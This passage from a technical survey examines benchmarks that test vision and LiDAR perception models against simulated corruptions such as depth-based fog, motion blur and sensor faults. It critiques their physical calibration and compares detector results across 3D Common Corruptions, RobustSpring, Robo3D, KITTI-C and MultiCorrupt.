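Fog 3D is the only weather corruption in the set. It follows the standard optical model, in which fog both weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own. For a pixel *x* whose surface is at distance *d*,

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where *I* is the foggy image, *R* the clean one, *A* the light that the fog scatters from its surroundings, and *t* the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient β sets how thick the fog is.

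Both terms follow from dividing the fog into thin layers. A layer of thickness *dz* removes a fraction β *dz* of the light that passes through it. Over a distance *d*, these repeated losses leave a share of $e^{-\beta d}$. The same layer also scatters an amount *A*β *dz* of surrounding light towards the camera, and if the layer is at distance *z*, a share of $e^{-\beta z}$ of that light arrives. Adding up all the layers between the camera and the object gives

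$$\int_0^d A\,\beta\,e^{-\beta z}\,dz = A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

With β at 0.02 per metre, *t* is 0.82 at 10 metres and 0.14 at 100 metres. Suppose a pedestrian is 50 brightness steps darker than the road surface at the same distance. The fog adds equal light to both, so the difference shrinks to *t* times 50, which is 41 steps at 10 metres and 7 at 100.

YAMLE's version of ImageNet-C's level 3 fog leaves about 29% of the local contrast everywhere in the image. In this example's fog, that would be correct only for objects 63 metres away. A car at 5 metres should keep 90% of its contrast, and a truck at 150 metres should keep only 5%.

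#### What the fog equation leaves out

The equation assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere and that light scatters only once. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *RealX3D*, add that the equation leaves out the light lost between the lamp or sun and the object, so real objects in smoke are darker than it predicts. They photographed rooms with a camera on rails, filled the rooms with machine-made smoke and photographed them again from the same positions.

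The group then used the smoky images to test programs that reconstruct a scene and render it from new viewpoints. Four of the programs model scattering and had done well on synthetic tests. In real smoke, their renderings scored between 7.6 and 10.8 decibels of PSNR against the clean photographs, while a standard program that doesn't account for smoke scored 9.8.

That is a poor result for methods built on this kind of physics, but it doesn't show that the equation fails for roads in daylight. Some of the programs came from underwater imaging, and the smoke was in sealed rooms lit by studio lamps. Night driving may be closer to those conditions, because headlight beams also have to pass through fog before reaching an object.

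The colour of *A* may matter as well. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests systems that search for people in aerial images of disasters, found that simulated dust harmed detection more than simulated smoke. It proposes swapping the two colours while keeping the transmission fixed, to test whether colour is the reason. It also acknowledges that its severity levels are tied to physical quantities but were not fitted to field measurements.

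Depth-based fog has not replaced the older kind. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) mixes each driving image with a random cloud pattern at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8, regardless of distance. *Test-Time Training for Robust Text-Guided Open-Vocabulary Object Counting* (2026) uses the optical model, with depth estimated by the network Depth Anything V2. It adds fog only to outdoor images, a sensible restriction that 3D Common Corruptions lacks.

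### Overlap with ImageNet-C

Kar and colleagues matched the strength of their corruptions to ImageNet-C's so that the new set would not look harder just because its effects were stronger. They measured strength by structural similarity (SSIM) on 16,000 indoor test images from Taskonomy. If a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted it until the average SSIM was the same at each of the five severity levels. They kept most of the others in a similar SSIM range. The view changes and semantic corruptions have no such levels, so the group rendered 32,000 Replica images with smoothly changing settings instead.

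Near focus leaves part of the image sharp, so the rest has to be blurrier than under ImageNet-C's defocus blur to reach the same average SSIM.

At these levels, the 3D corruptions aren't harder overall than ImageNet-C's. A transformer trained on Omnidata predicted surface normals with an error of 6.43 under ImageNet-C's corruptions and 6.13 under the 3D ones. Two networks trained on Taskonomy also did slightly better under the 3D corruptions. After further training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, the transformer's error was slightly higher under the 3D corruptions (5.94) than under ImageNet-C's (5.78), so part of its improvement was specific to the corruptions it had trained on.

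Kar's group also asked whether the new 3D corruptions duplicate the older 2D ones. For each pair of corruptions, they correlated the errors each caused in a network's predictions of surface normals. A high correlation would mean the second corruption in a pair adds little information. The mean correlation was 0.32 within the 2D set, 0.28 within the 3D set and 0.30 between the sets.

The low values show that the 3D corruptions aren't copies of the 2D ones. But the three averages are nearly the same, so a 3D corruption differs from a 2D one about as much as two 2D corruptions do from each other. Adding a few unrelated pixel effects to ImageNet-C might have produced similar numbers. A direct test of geometry's effect would compare each corruption with a version that uses the same depth for the whole image.

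### How far the evidence for realism goes

The main check on realism compares the focus blur with blur made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. Kar and colleagues took images from Hypersim, a set of computer-generated indoor scenes with exact depth, and created 200 near-focused and far-focused versions with each method. They ran the same network on both sets and correlated its errors. The correlation was 0.80, clearly higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur or for shot noise, which served as a control.

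So the fast program is a good substitute for the slow one, at least for focus. A correlation of 0.80 means that errors on one set of images account for about 64% of the variation in errors on the other. However, neither set consists of photographs taken through a lens. Part of the agreement could also come from both programs keeping the same region sharp, whereas ImageNet-C's blur leaves no region sharp. The paper also shows predictions on photographs from a real camera and on YouTube videos, but without correct answers to score them against.

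No comparable check covers the fog, motion blur or lighting corruptions. Taskonomy, Replica and Hypersim contain only indoor scenes, where fog is rare and few surfaces are more than several metres away. Good agreement on focus blur indoors is therefore little evidence about how well the method simulates fog outdoors.

#### Estimated instead of measured depth

Most photographs come without a depth map, so Kar's group tested whether an estimated one is good enough. Using three of the corruptions, they generated 1,280 corrupted Replica images twice, once with the true depth and once with depth from MiDaS, a network that estimates it from a single picture. The errors of a network tested on both versions had a correlation of 0.79, and the group concluded that estimated depth is an effective approximation.

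Street scenes are harder for this method. MiDaS estimates which surfaces are nearer but doesn't give distances in metres, so the tester has to choose a scale before setting β. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) found in *The 3D Mirage* that depth networks can also predict 3D structure that isn't there when a flat or gently curved surface has an ambiguous pattern. A fog program using such a depth map would put thicker fog on the parts of a mural that seem farther away.

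Kar and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their set of corruptions an imperfect but useful approximation that can't be better than its 3D data, and say it isn't exhaustive. They didn't balance the number of noise, blur and other effects, and they tested mostly depth and surface normal estimation, with only small experiments on object recognition. They also didn't attempt a comprehensive comparison of robust models.

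### Image classifiers and object detectors

To test classifiers, Kar's group applied their corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs to make ImageNet-3DCC. ImageNet has no meshes, so the benchmark omits the corruptions that add lamps or change the viewpoint. Classifiers are scored by mean corruption error, as in ImageNet-C. The group found similar trends on both benchmarks, but some training methods compared differently. For example, ANT (which trains on noise) beat AugMix (which mixes several image operations) on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-3DCC.

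Later results suggest that models rank in almost the same order on both benchmarks. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for eleven models before applying its training method. Scores for six of the models are below, and lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 | 62.3 |
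| WideResNet-50 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2 | 82.8 |

All eleven models rank in the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, apart from one tie on ImageNet-C, so a developer who only wants to choose among them would learn little from ImageNet-3DCC. It is more useful for judging a training method. For example, Yang and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC.

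*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* finds that a detector's average score under the 2D corruptions correlates very strongly with its average under the 3D ones. The paper advises researchers who want to compare detectors to run only the 2D set, which takes less compute.

The correlation is weak evidence that geometry adds nothing. Of DetecBench's eight 3D corruptions, colour quantization, ISO noise and low light don't use depth. Almost every detector fails under the two motion blurs and the fog, so these three can hardly affect the ranking. That leaves near and far focus as the only depth-based effects that can distinguish between detectors.

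The failure in fog is odd, because fog that thickens with distance should leave nearby objects visible. The depth scale may explain it, since Kar and colleagues matched their fog levels on indoor scenes. Leaving 29% of the contrast on a wall 3 metres away requires a β of about 0.42 per metre, which lets through only 0.2% of the light from an object at 15 metres. If the testers used indoor settings for COCO's outdoor pictures, many of the images would show little except fog.

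A depth scale that is too small would also lengthen the smears in both motion blurs. If this happened, the near-zero scores reflect badly calibrated test images, not a particular weakness to realistic effects. Measuring the corrupted COCO images, as Becker and colleagues did for ImageNet-C's effects, could settle the question.

### Optical flow and stereo

Some vision tasks depend on matching points between images. Optical flow estimation measures how each pixel moves from one video frame to the next. Stereo programs match pictures from two side-by-side cameras and calculate distance from disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the pictures. Scene flow combines the two to recover 3D motion. Adding a separate random snow texture to each image would be unrealistic for these tasks, because the flakes should fall from frame to frame and both cameras should record the same ones.

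*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) is a test for these tasks built from computer-generated stereo video. It uses the nineteen ImageNet-C effects, including the four tuning corruptions, and adds rain. Its snow, rain and fog use the scene's geometry. The snow and rain are particles that move through the 3D scene, and the fog follows the same optical model as Kar's. Most of the other effects are consistent over time or between the cameras but don't use depth.

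Each corruption has only one severity level, because a single scene-flow model already produces 2.1 terabytes of results. The group adjusted most corruptions to an SSIM of about 0.7 but chose 0.2 for noise, since SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur.

Their score compares a model's predictions on clean and corrupted images, not its predictions with the correct answer. If $f_i(I)$ is the predicted movement of pixel *i* in the clean image and $f_i(I^c)$ the prediction in the corrupted one, the score is the average difference over all pixels Ω:

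$$R = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega} \lVert f_i(I) - f_i(I^c) \rVert$$

Lower is more robust. A useless model that always gives the same output would score a perfect 0, so the benchmark reports accuracy separately. Here are some of the results for optical flow, in pixels:

| Model | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Fog | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.21 | 1.49 | 1.20 | 8.54 | 16.73 |
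| GMFlow | 0.33 | 4.70 | 0.80 | 3.60 | 8.60 |
| RAFT | 0.92 | 7.43 | 1.97 | 7.16 | 42.41 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 1.74 | 39.79 | 63.71 |

Fog, snow and rain all have an SSIM of 0.70, yet rain changes these models' predictions more than ten times as much as fog. As on Pascal-C, SSIM is a poor guide to difficulty. The result also shows a gap in 3D Common Corruptions, because its only weather effect is fog, the mildest of the three for most of the nine flow models.

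To check whether the rain scores only reflected the movement of the drops, which a flow program could reasonably report, Oei and colleagues left out every pixel that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image. The scores changed by at most 5%, so the rain also disturbs predictions for the scene around the drops.

A few extreme values can determine a model's rank. FlowNet2 is second to last of the nine models by average score but third by median, because it is robust to most effects but performs very badly in snow and rain. The worst condition varies between stereo models. Rain shifts RAFT-Stereo's disparities by 79 pixels on average, while fog shifts them by less than 2. For a version of LEAStereo trained on synthetic scenes, the shift is 22 pixels in rain but 81 under Gaussian noise.

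In one check on real images, Oei's group compared the flow models' accuracy on the noisiest tenth of KITTI frames with their accuracy on the rest. Models that were relatively robust to simulated noise were usually robust on the noisy frames too, with FlowFormer the only outlier. This result supports the noise scores but doesn't cover rain, snow or fog, the effects that use depth.

### Depth estimation and 3D reconstruction

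In a fully computer-generated scene, a tester can change the objects themselves and still have exact ground truth. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) does this for networks that estimate depth from one image. The networks were fairly robust to changes in lighting and object position, but less robust to occlusion and new surface materials. 3D Common Corruptions includes occlusion but not material changes.

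Newer models take several photographs and estimate the camera positions and the 3D shape of the scene in one pass. They can fail even when the image quality is unchanged. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) varied how far the cameras were spread around an object. With a wide spread, the models VGGT and Pi3X produced inconsistent shapes and surfaces that the photographs didn't support, while the related VGGT-Ω was less affected.

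Liu and colleagues tested four such models on degraded photographs of real rooms that they had also scanned with a laser. The degradations include darkness, smoke, blur, reflections and moving objects. In the results below, the camera score is higher when more of the estimated camera positions are nearly right. The surface score, F1, combines the share of predicted points that lie within 5 centimetres of a real surface and the share of the real surface that the predicted points cover.

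| Model | Camera score, clean → degraded | Depth error in cm, clean → degraded | Surface F1, clean → degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 86.1 → 82.7 | 6.1 → 13.9 | 22.4 → 14.0 |
| Pi3 | 86.6 → 76.2 | 6.5 → 14.3 | 38.0 → 22.4 |
| MapAnything | 61.2 → 48.5 | 16.4 → 27.7 | 78.2 → 55.7 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 89.7 → 59.9 | 5.3 → 15.6 | 63.6 → 44.1 |

Depth Anything 3 has the best camera score and the smallest depth error on clean images, but VGGT does better on both when the images are degraded. Liu and colleagues judge VGGT and Pi3 the more robust models overall. But the surface scores of these two models drop more. VGGT loses 38% of its clean F1 and Pi3 loses 41%, compared with 29% for MapAnything and 31% for Depth Anything 3. VGGT and Pi3 also have much lower F1 on clean images.

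Blur degraded the estimated camera positions the most. The surfaces were degraded most by moving objects and reflections, which are not among Kar's corruptions.

ImageNet-C's uniform blur would be a fair imitation of the blur in Liu's defocused photographs. The group set the lens to focus at 0.6 metres in rooms where they would normally have focused at 3 to 5 metres. By the lens formula, an object at 5 metres is then only about 10% blurrier than one at 3 metres. Layered blur is needed mainly when part of the scene is in focus.

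Even this benchmark simulates its motion blur. To get a sharp and a blurred picture from exactly the same position, Liu's group reconstructed each room in 3D and averaged 64 rendered views along a path a few centimetres long. 3D Common Corruptions uses the same principle, but a reconstruction from many photographs leaves much less background to invent.

When images contain little usable information, reconstruction models can also produce a plausible room from what they learned in training. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) found that relying on this prior knowledge makes VGGT, Depth Anything 3 and an earlier model, DUSt3R, more robust to altered inputs but can lead them to invent geometry. A stability score like the one in RobustSpring would still be good if an invented wall stayed in the same place, whereas comparing the reconstruction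 with a laser scan of the room would reveal the error.

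## Corrupted LiDAR and multi-camera data for driving

Liu's group used a laser scan as the ground truth for a room's shape. But on a car, the laser scanner is one of the sensors under test, and weather degrades its measurements too.

A LiDAR sends short pulses of near-infrared light and times the echoes. If an echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Each echo becomes a point with a position and an intensity, which is the strength of the returned light. KITTI's scanner has 64 laser beams at different vertical angles, and the one in nuScenes has 32.

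Most ImageNet-C corruptions have no counterpart in LiDAR data, because a scan has no colours, focus or JPEG blocks. *Robo3D*, by Kong, Liu and colleagues, judges most of the well-studied image corruptions unrealistic or unsuitable for LiDAR. Gaussian noise exists for both sensors, but it changes a pixel's brightness in a photograph and a point's position in a scan. LiDAR scanners typically fail by missing points or recording points where there is nothing.

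### Fog in a laser scan

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, turn a clear-weather scan into a foggy one by recalculating the echo behind each point. Fog weakens light by a factor of $e^{-\alpha R}$ over a distance *R*, as in the fog model for images. A laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the echo from an object at distance *R* falls to

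$$P_{fog} = e^{-2\alpha R}\,P_{clear}$$

The thickest simulated fog has an α of 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres. LiDAR light crosses the fog twice, so from an object 30 metres away the scanner receives $e^{-2 \times 0.06 \times 30}$, or 2.7%, of the light it would get in clear air. At 10 metres it receives 30%. The light a camera uses crosses the fog only once, so with the same α the camera would keep 17% of the contrast at 30 metres.

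The droplets also reflect some of the pulse. Hahner's group describe everything that can send light back from a distance *R*, when the solid object is at $R_0$, as

$$H(R) = \frac{e^{-2\alpha R}\,\xi(R)}{R^2}\Big(\beta\,U(R_0 - R) + \beta_0\,\delta(R - R_0)\Big)$$

The β term represents the fog, which fills the space in front of the object (*U* is 1 there and 0 behind it). The β₀ term represents the object as a single spike at $R_0$. The factor ξ is zero very close to the scanner, where the spot lit by the laser is outside the receiver's field of view, and reaches 1 within two metres. Dividing by *R*² makes the fog's echo strongest close to the car, regardless of what lies further away.

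The program compares the two echoes for every point. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place with a lower intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point towards the car, to the distance where the fog's echo peaks. It then multiplies that distance by a random factor between a half and two, since otherwise all the false points would lie on a circle around the scanner. A real scanner can also miss an echo that is too weak, but the program never deletes points.

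This explains a pattern in real foggy scans. In one of the group's examples, the false points appear only to the right of the road, where there is open space behind a guardrail. The hill on the left is so near that its echo is stronger than the fog's.

Two simplifications limit the realism. The program starts from existing points, so a pulse that went into empty sky and returned nothing in clear weather can't produce a false point in fog. It also uses one reflectivity β₀ for every surface, which the group chose by hand to make the intensities resemble those in real foggy scans. As a result, a point's measured intensity cancels out when the program compares the two echoes. A black car and a white van at the same distance lose their points at the same fog density, although the black car's weaker echo should disappear first.

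#### The test in real fog

Hahner and colleagues tested their simulation on Seeing Through Fog, a driving dataset with labelled scans from real bad weather. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes, once as recorded and once with simulated fog of random thickness mixed in. The scores below are AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and moderate difficulty. The first three columns are for detectors trained without simulated fog.

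| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Dense fog, trained with simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

Light fog lowers the detectors' scores by 5 to 8 points, and dense fog lowers them by 31 to 39. Training with simulated fog recovers between 1.0 and 4.6 points in dense fog, or 3 to 13% of the loss. An older simulation with less accurate physics, fitted to measurements in a 30-metre fog chamber, does worse for all five detectors, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Much of the remaining loss may be impossible to recover through training, because a detector can't find a car that has no LiDAR points left.

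The results for cyclists mean little, because the dense-fog test set contains only 28 of them, compared with 1,186 cars.

The experiment shows that simulated fog is useful as training data. Later benchmarks use the same program to test detectors, but the experiment doesn't establish that a detector's score in simulated fog predicts its score in real fog.

### Twenty-seven corruptions for lasers and cameras

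In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues built a benchmark by corrupting the validation data of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset at five severity levels. They grouped their 27 corruptions by cause.

| Cause | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather (4) | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor (10) | LiDAR: fewer points, missing patches, crosstalk from other scanners, narrowed field of view, three kinds of noise. Camera: three kinds of noise |
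| Motion (3) | Faulty motion compensation, fast-moving objects, motion blur |
| Object (8) | Five kinds of missing or noisy points on objects; shearing, scaling and rotating the objects |
| Alignment (2) | Sensors out of position, sensors out of step in time |

The group tested 19 different detectors, several of them on more than one dataset, for a total of 24 tests. They scored the detectors with mPC, under another name, and with a relative corruption error equal to 1 − rPC. These are results on nuScenes for a LiDAR-only detector, a camera-only detector and one that combines both. The score is an AP that accepts a detection if its centre is close enough to the true centre, instead of measuring overlap.

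| Corruption | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Gaussian noise in camera images | – | 15.0 | 64.4 |
| Narrowed LiDAR field of view | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Faulty motion compensation | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |
| Fast-moving objects | 44.3 | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| Average of all that apply | 49.8 | 22.8 | 61.0 |

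#### Motion

Dong and colleagues conclude that motion corruptions do the most harm. On nuScenes, these corruptions reduce the scores of LiDAR-only detectors by more than half and those of detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras by about 30%. Most of this drop comes from one corruption, which adds random errors to the car's recorded motion. A LiDAR takes its measurements one after another while the car moves, so software uses the recorded motion to shift the points to where they would have been at a single moment. Errors in that record skew the whole scan.

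The errors in the rotation matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02 at the lowest severity level and 0.10 at the highest. An error of 0.10 in one entry moves a point 30 metres ahead by 3 metres, more than the width of a car. Whether motion is the greatest danger depends on how often a car's positioning system is that far wrong, and the severity levels were not fitted to measurements of such errors.

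Averaging over a group of corruptions can also hide a large drop. A narrowed field of view lowers CenterPoint's score from 59.3 to 20.8, but the group average is still 50.3 because the group also includes six mild LiDAR corruptions. No LiDAR-only detector could withstand a narrowed field of view, because objects in the missing part of the scan remain in the ground-truth labels.

KITTI lacks the data needed to simulate faulty motion compensation, so the finding rests mainly on nuScenes. On KITTI, four of the six LiDAR-only detectors score lowest under shearing, which slants each car's shape in a way that is hard to match to anything a car does on the road.

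#### Cameras alone and cameras with LiDAR

On nuScenes, the four camera-only detectors lose an average of 45% to 57% of their clean score, and the LiDAR-only CenterPoint loses 16%. Dong and colleagues warn that these averages cover different corruptions, because camera noise doesn't apply to LiDAR. But the gap remains on the eight corruptions that affect both sensors, where BEVFormer loses 39% of its clean score, CenterPoint 14% and BEVFusion 11%.

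The comparison still has a problem, which is clearest in the row for snow. The LiDAR snow comes from a physical simulation of flakes in the beam, while the camera snow is an ImageNet-C-style image effect with its own severity numbers. BEVFormer may be very fragile in snow, or the image effect may represent much heavier snowfall than the simulation does.

Combining LiDAR and cameras clearly helps on nuScenes, where all three combined detectors lose only about 11% on average. On KITTI it doesn't help in bad weather. In simulated fog, all six LiDAR-only detectors beat both combined ones, EPNet and Focals Conv, neither of which reaches 45 AP. Five of the six beat both in snow, and four do in rain. Dong's group explains that accurate images protect a combined detector when only the LiDAR scan is noisy, but that when both sensors are affected, both degrade its results. However, the combined detectors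 on nuScenes cope with snow even though it affects both sensors there too.

How a detector combines its sensors also affects its robustness. TransFusion loses only 2.5% to camera noise, while FUTR3D loses 12.9%. Under faulty motion compensation, which distorts the LiDAR scan, TransFusion's score falls to 9.0, while FUTR3D has the highest score of all the detectors, 31.9.

The effect of a single corruption can also vary between datasets. Snow cuts PointPillars' score by more than half on KITTI but barely changes it on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues think detectors trained on nuScenes have learned to handle weather from its rainy scenes. The scoring may also contribute, since KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, and a box that is slightly too short can fail that test even if its centre is in the right place.

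### Robo3D and its baselines

Robo3D tests only LiDAR models, but it covers segmentation, where the model labels every point, as well as detection. It has eight corruptions at three severity levels, and Kong and colleagues ran 34 models and variants on them:

- Fog follows Hahner's program, and snow follows a similar one that places flakes in the path of each beam.
- Wet ground reflects part of each pulse away, and the program deletes ground points whose echo falls below the scanner's noise floor.
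- Missing beams represent dust or insects on the scanner.
- Crosstalk, from the pulses of other cars' scanners, displaces a random share of the points by a large distance.
- Incomplete echo deletes points on cars, bicycles and motorcycles, because dark paint returns little light. The boxes stay, since the vehicle is still there.
- Cross-sensor removes beams and thins out the rest, to imitate a cheaper scanner.
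- Motion blur shifts every point by a small random amount.

The last of these, motion blur, shares little with the camera corruption beyond its name. A LiDAR scanner has no shutter, and a moving car skews a scan in a regular way, displacing neighbouring points together. The corruption instead shifts each point independently at random, which is closer to ranging noise. Dong's faulty motion compensation better imitates what motion does to a scan.

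Two scores, mean corruption error (mCE) and mean resilience rate (mRR), summarise the results. mCE is calculated as in ImageNet-C, but the baseline is CenterPoint for detection and MinkUNet for segmentation instead of AlexNet. A score above 100 means that a model does worse than its baseline. mRR is the same measure as rPC. On SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with labelled points, MinkUNet has an mRR of 81.9%.

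Kong and colleagues found that the newest segmentation models had better clean scores than the baseline, MinkUNet, but were often less robust. On SemanticKITTI, 2DPASS has an mCE of 106.1 and GFNet 108.7. Corruption errors are measured relative to MinkUNet, so they also depend on how well MinkUNet handles each corruption. GFNet's error is 199 for crosstalk and 62 for motion blur on SemanticKITTI, but 45 for crosstalk and 153 for motion blur on nuScenes. Nearly every other design shows the same pattern on nuScenes, so MinkUNet itself probably handles crosstalk badly and small shifts such as motion blur well on that dataset.

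Detectors are more robust than segmentation models to motion blur and crosstalk, because a few displaced points hardly change the outline of a car, whereas a segmentation model has to label each displaced point. Segmentation models are more robust to fog, wet ground and snow.

#### Two datasets called KITTI-C

Both groups published their data in 2023 under the names KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Dong's KITTI-C applies 24 corruptions at five levels to each validation scene, and Kong's applies eight at three levels. The five detectors that appear in both come out in a different order:

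| Detector | Dong and colleagues: average AP (higher is better) | Kong and colleagues: mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 72.6 | 90.0 |
| SECOND | 70.5 | 95.9 |
| Part-A² (two versions in Robo3D) | 69.9 | 82.2 and 88.6 |
| PointRCNN | 67.7 | 91.9 |
| PointPillars | 65.5 | 110.7 |

SECOND ranks second of the five detectors on one KITTI-C and fourth on the other, and only the last-place detector is the same on both. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a third KITTI-C, with four kinds of weather at two levels. A KITTI-C score can't be interpreted without knowing which group's version was used.

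### Lost cameras, frozen frames and missing beams

Many driving systems merge the images from all their cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, so one failed camera leaves a gap in the map. ImageNet-C can't represent one camera failing while five others keep working, because it corrupts one photograph at a time. In 2023, Xie, Kong and colleagues released RoboBEV, which tests camera-only versions of these systems with eight corruptions, including damaged cameras and lost frames as well as brightness, darkness and bad weather.

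*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR by applying ten corruptions to nuScenes at three severity levels. The missing-camera corruption drops each camera's frame with a probability of 20, 40 or 60%, and the timing corruption replaces the current data with an earlier frame at the same rates. Two others thin out the LiDAR scan, one by deleting 70, 80 or 90% of the points at random and the other by keeping only 16, 8 or 4 of the 32 beams.

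The table shows what share of its clean score each detector keeps, averaged over the three levels. The score is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines AP with the accuracy of each box's size, direction and other properties.

| Fault | CMT | TransFusion | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cameras | 97% | 99% | 97% | 84% |
| Frozen frames | 79% | 78% | 74% | 77% |
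| Points deleted at random | 93% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| Beams missing | 79% | 63% | 68% | 66% |
| Fog | 81% | 75% | 75% | 58% |

Losing cameras hardly affects most of these detectors, which suggests that they rely mainly on the LiDAR scan. TransFusion uses only the scan to decide where to look for objects, so it is the least affected by missing cameras and the most affected by missing beams. CMT does best on average. It was trained with one sensor randomly switched off, and it keeps the two sensors' data separate for longer than DeepInteraction, which mixes them early.

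Losing whole beams from a LiDAR scan harms detection far more than deleting points at random, even though it removes fewer points (about 71%, compared with 80% on average for random deletion). Random deletion leaves a few points on every car, but missing beams open wide gaps in the scan, and a distant pedestrian can fall into one. A benchmark that tested only random deletion would therefore overstate how safe these detectors are.

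#### A repair method from 2026

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an add-on for bird's-eye-view systems with a RoboBEV-style test. The add-on predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, then takes from the damaged images only what fits the prediction. When cameras fail, it raises the NDS of the camera-only detector BEVFormer from 29.8 to 51.2, compared with 51.8 on clean images.

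The figures for the unrepaired systems are puzzling. Lift-Splat-Shoot, an early bird's-eye-view model, has an IoU of 33.0 for vehicles on clean images, but between 8.1 and 10.7 under each of seven unrelated corruptions, from fog to dead cameras. Corruption tests rarely produce such uniform results, and some step common to all the corrupted images may be responsible.

A comparison with MultiCorrupt strengthens that suspicion. Both tests ran BEVFusion with an average of just over two of its six cameras missing. It kept 97% of its clean NDS in MultiCorrupt and 74% in Zhuo's test. The size of the improvement depends on how far the original system falls, so it will remain uncertain until someone explains this difference.

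Zhuo's "lost frame" fault is unusual because it replaces one camera's image with another's, so the system may receive an image of the road behind the car in place of the road ahead. A camera that loses its connection would more likely deliver no image or repeat its last one.

The group also corrupted 50 frames in a row and found that the repaired map hardly got worse. This is reassuring for faults that move around. But if one camera stays dark, a car that first appears in that direction is in neither the old map nor the new images, so there is no data from which to predict it.

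### Whether both sensors are in the same fog

A test that combines LiDAR and cameras needs simulated fog that affects both sensors as the same real fog would. Dong's group took the LiDAR fog from Hahner's physics-based simulation and the camera fog from general-purpose image effects. Huang and colleagues did the same and list their settings. At their low level, the LiDAR fog has an α of 0.005 per metre, and the image gets the mildest fog from the image augmentation library imgaug, plus a grey layer at 10% opacity. At the high level, α is 0.06 per metre and the grey layer has 50% opacity. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pairs of LiDAR and camera settings and adds an intermediate pair.

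Only the LiDAR settings correspond to a visibility in metres. The grey layer, like ImageNet-C's fog, can match real fog at only one distance, which follows from $e^{-\alpha d} = 1 - \text{opacity}$:

| α per metre | Visibility | Grey layer | Distance at which the layer matches the fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 10% | 21 m |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 30% | 18 m |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 50% | 12 m |

In the thickest fog, a truck 100 metres away should keep about 0.2% of its contrast, but the grey layer leaves 50%. The imgaug fog removes some more, by an amount that depends on the severity level rather than distance. The simulated fog therefore differs between the camera and the LiDAR, which can favour either sensor. Distant objects that real fog would hide stay visible in the camera images, while the effect on nearby objects in light fog may be much too strong.

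Huang's results suggest that it is. The tests corrupted one sensor at a time. In low fog, set to a visibility of 600 metres for the scanner, corrupting only the image lowered Focals Conv's score from 85.5 to 61.6 AP. Real fog of that thickness would leave 86% of the contrast on a car 30 metres away. High image fog gave almost the same score, 61.5. Corrupting only the scan lowered the score much less, to 75.0 in low fog and 72.4 in high fog.

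Focals Conv is unusually sensitive to low image fog, which cost the three other leading detectors in the study only 1 to 5 points. It is also one of the two combined detectors that did so badly in fog on Dong's KITTI-C, so at least part of the evidence that combined sensors fail in fog may come from an image effect that doesn't match the scan.

The same doubt applies to advice based on these tests. For the four leading detectors, averaged over all four kinds of weather, corrupting the scan lowered AP by about 14 points, and corrupting the image lowered it by about 6. Huang and colleagues recommend relying more on the camera in rain and snow, where the difference was largest. The advice is good if the simulated raindrops and snowflakes are equally dense for both sensors. If the image effects are too mild, following it would make a car rely more on its camera in weather that blocks the camera's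 view.

MultiCorrupt simulates weather more carefully. It sets fog by visibility, at 300, 150 and 50 metres, and converts the LiDAR settings into image fog so that both sensors get the same conditions. It also uses the same snowfall rate for both. The paper doesn't include the conversion formula, so readers would need to check the published code to see whether near and far objects fade correctly in the images.

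### Driving models that read instructions

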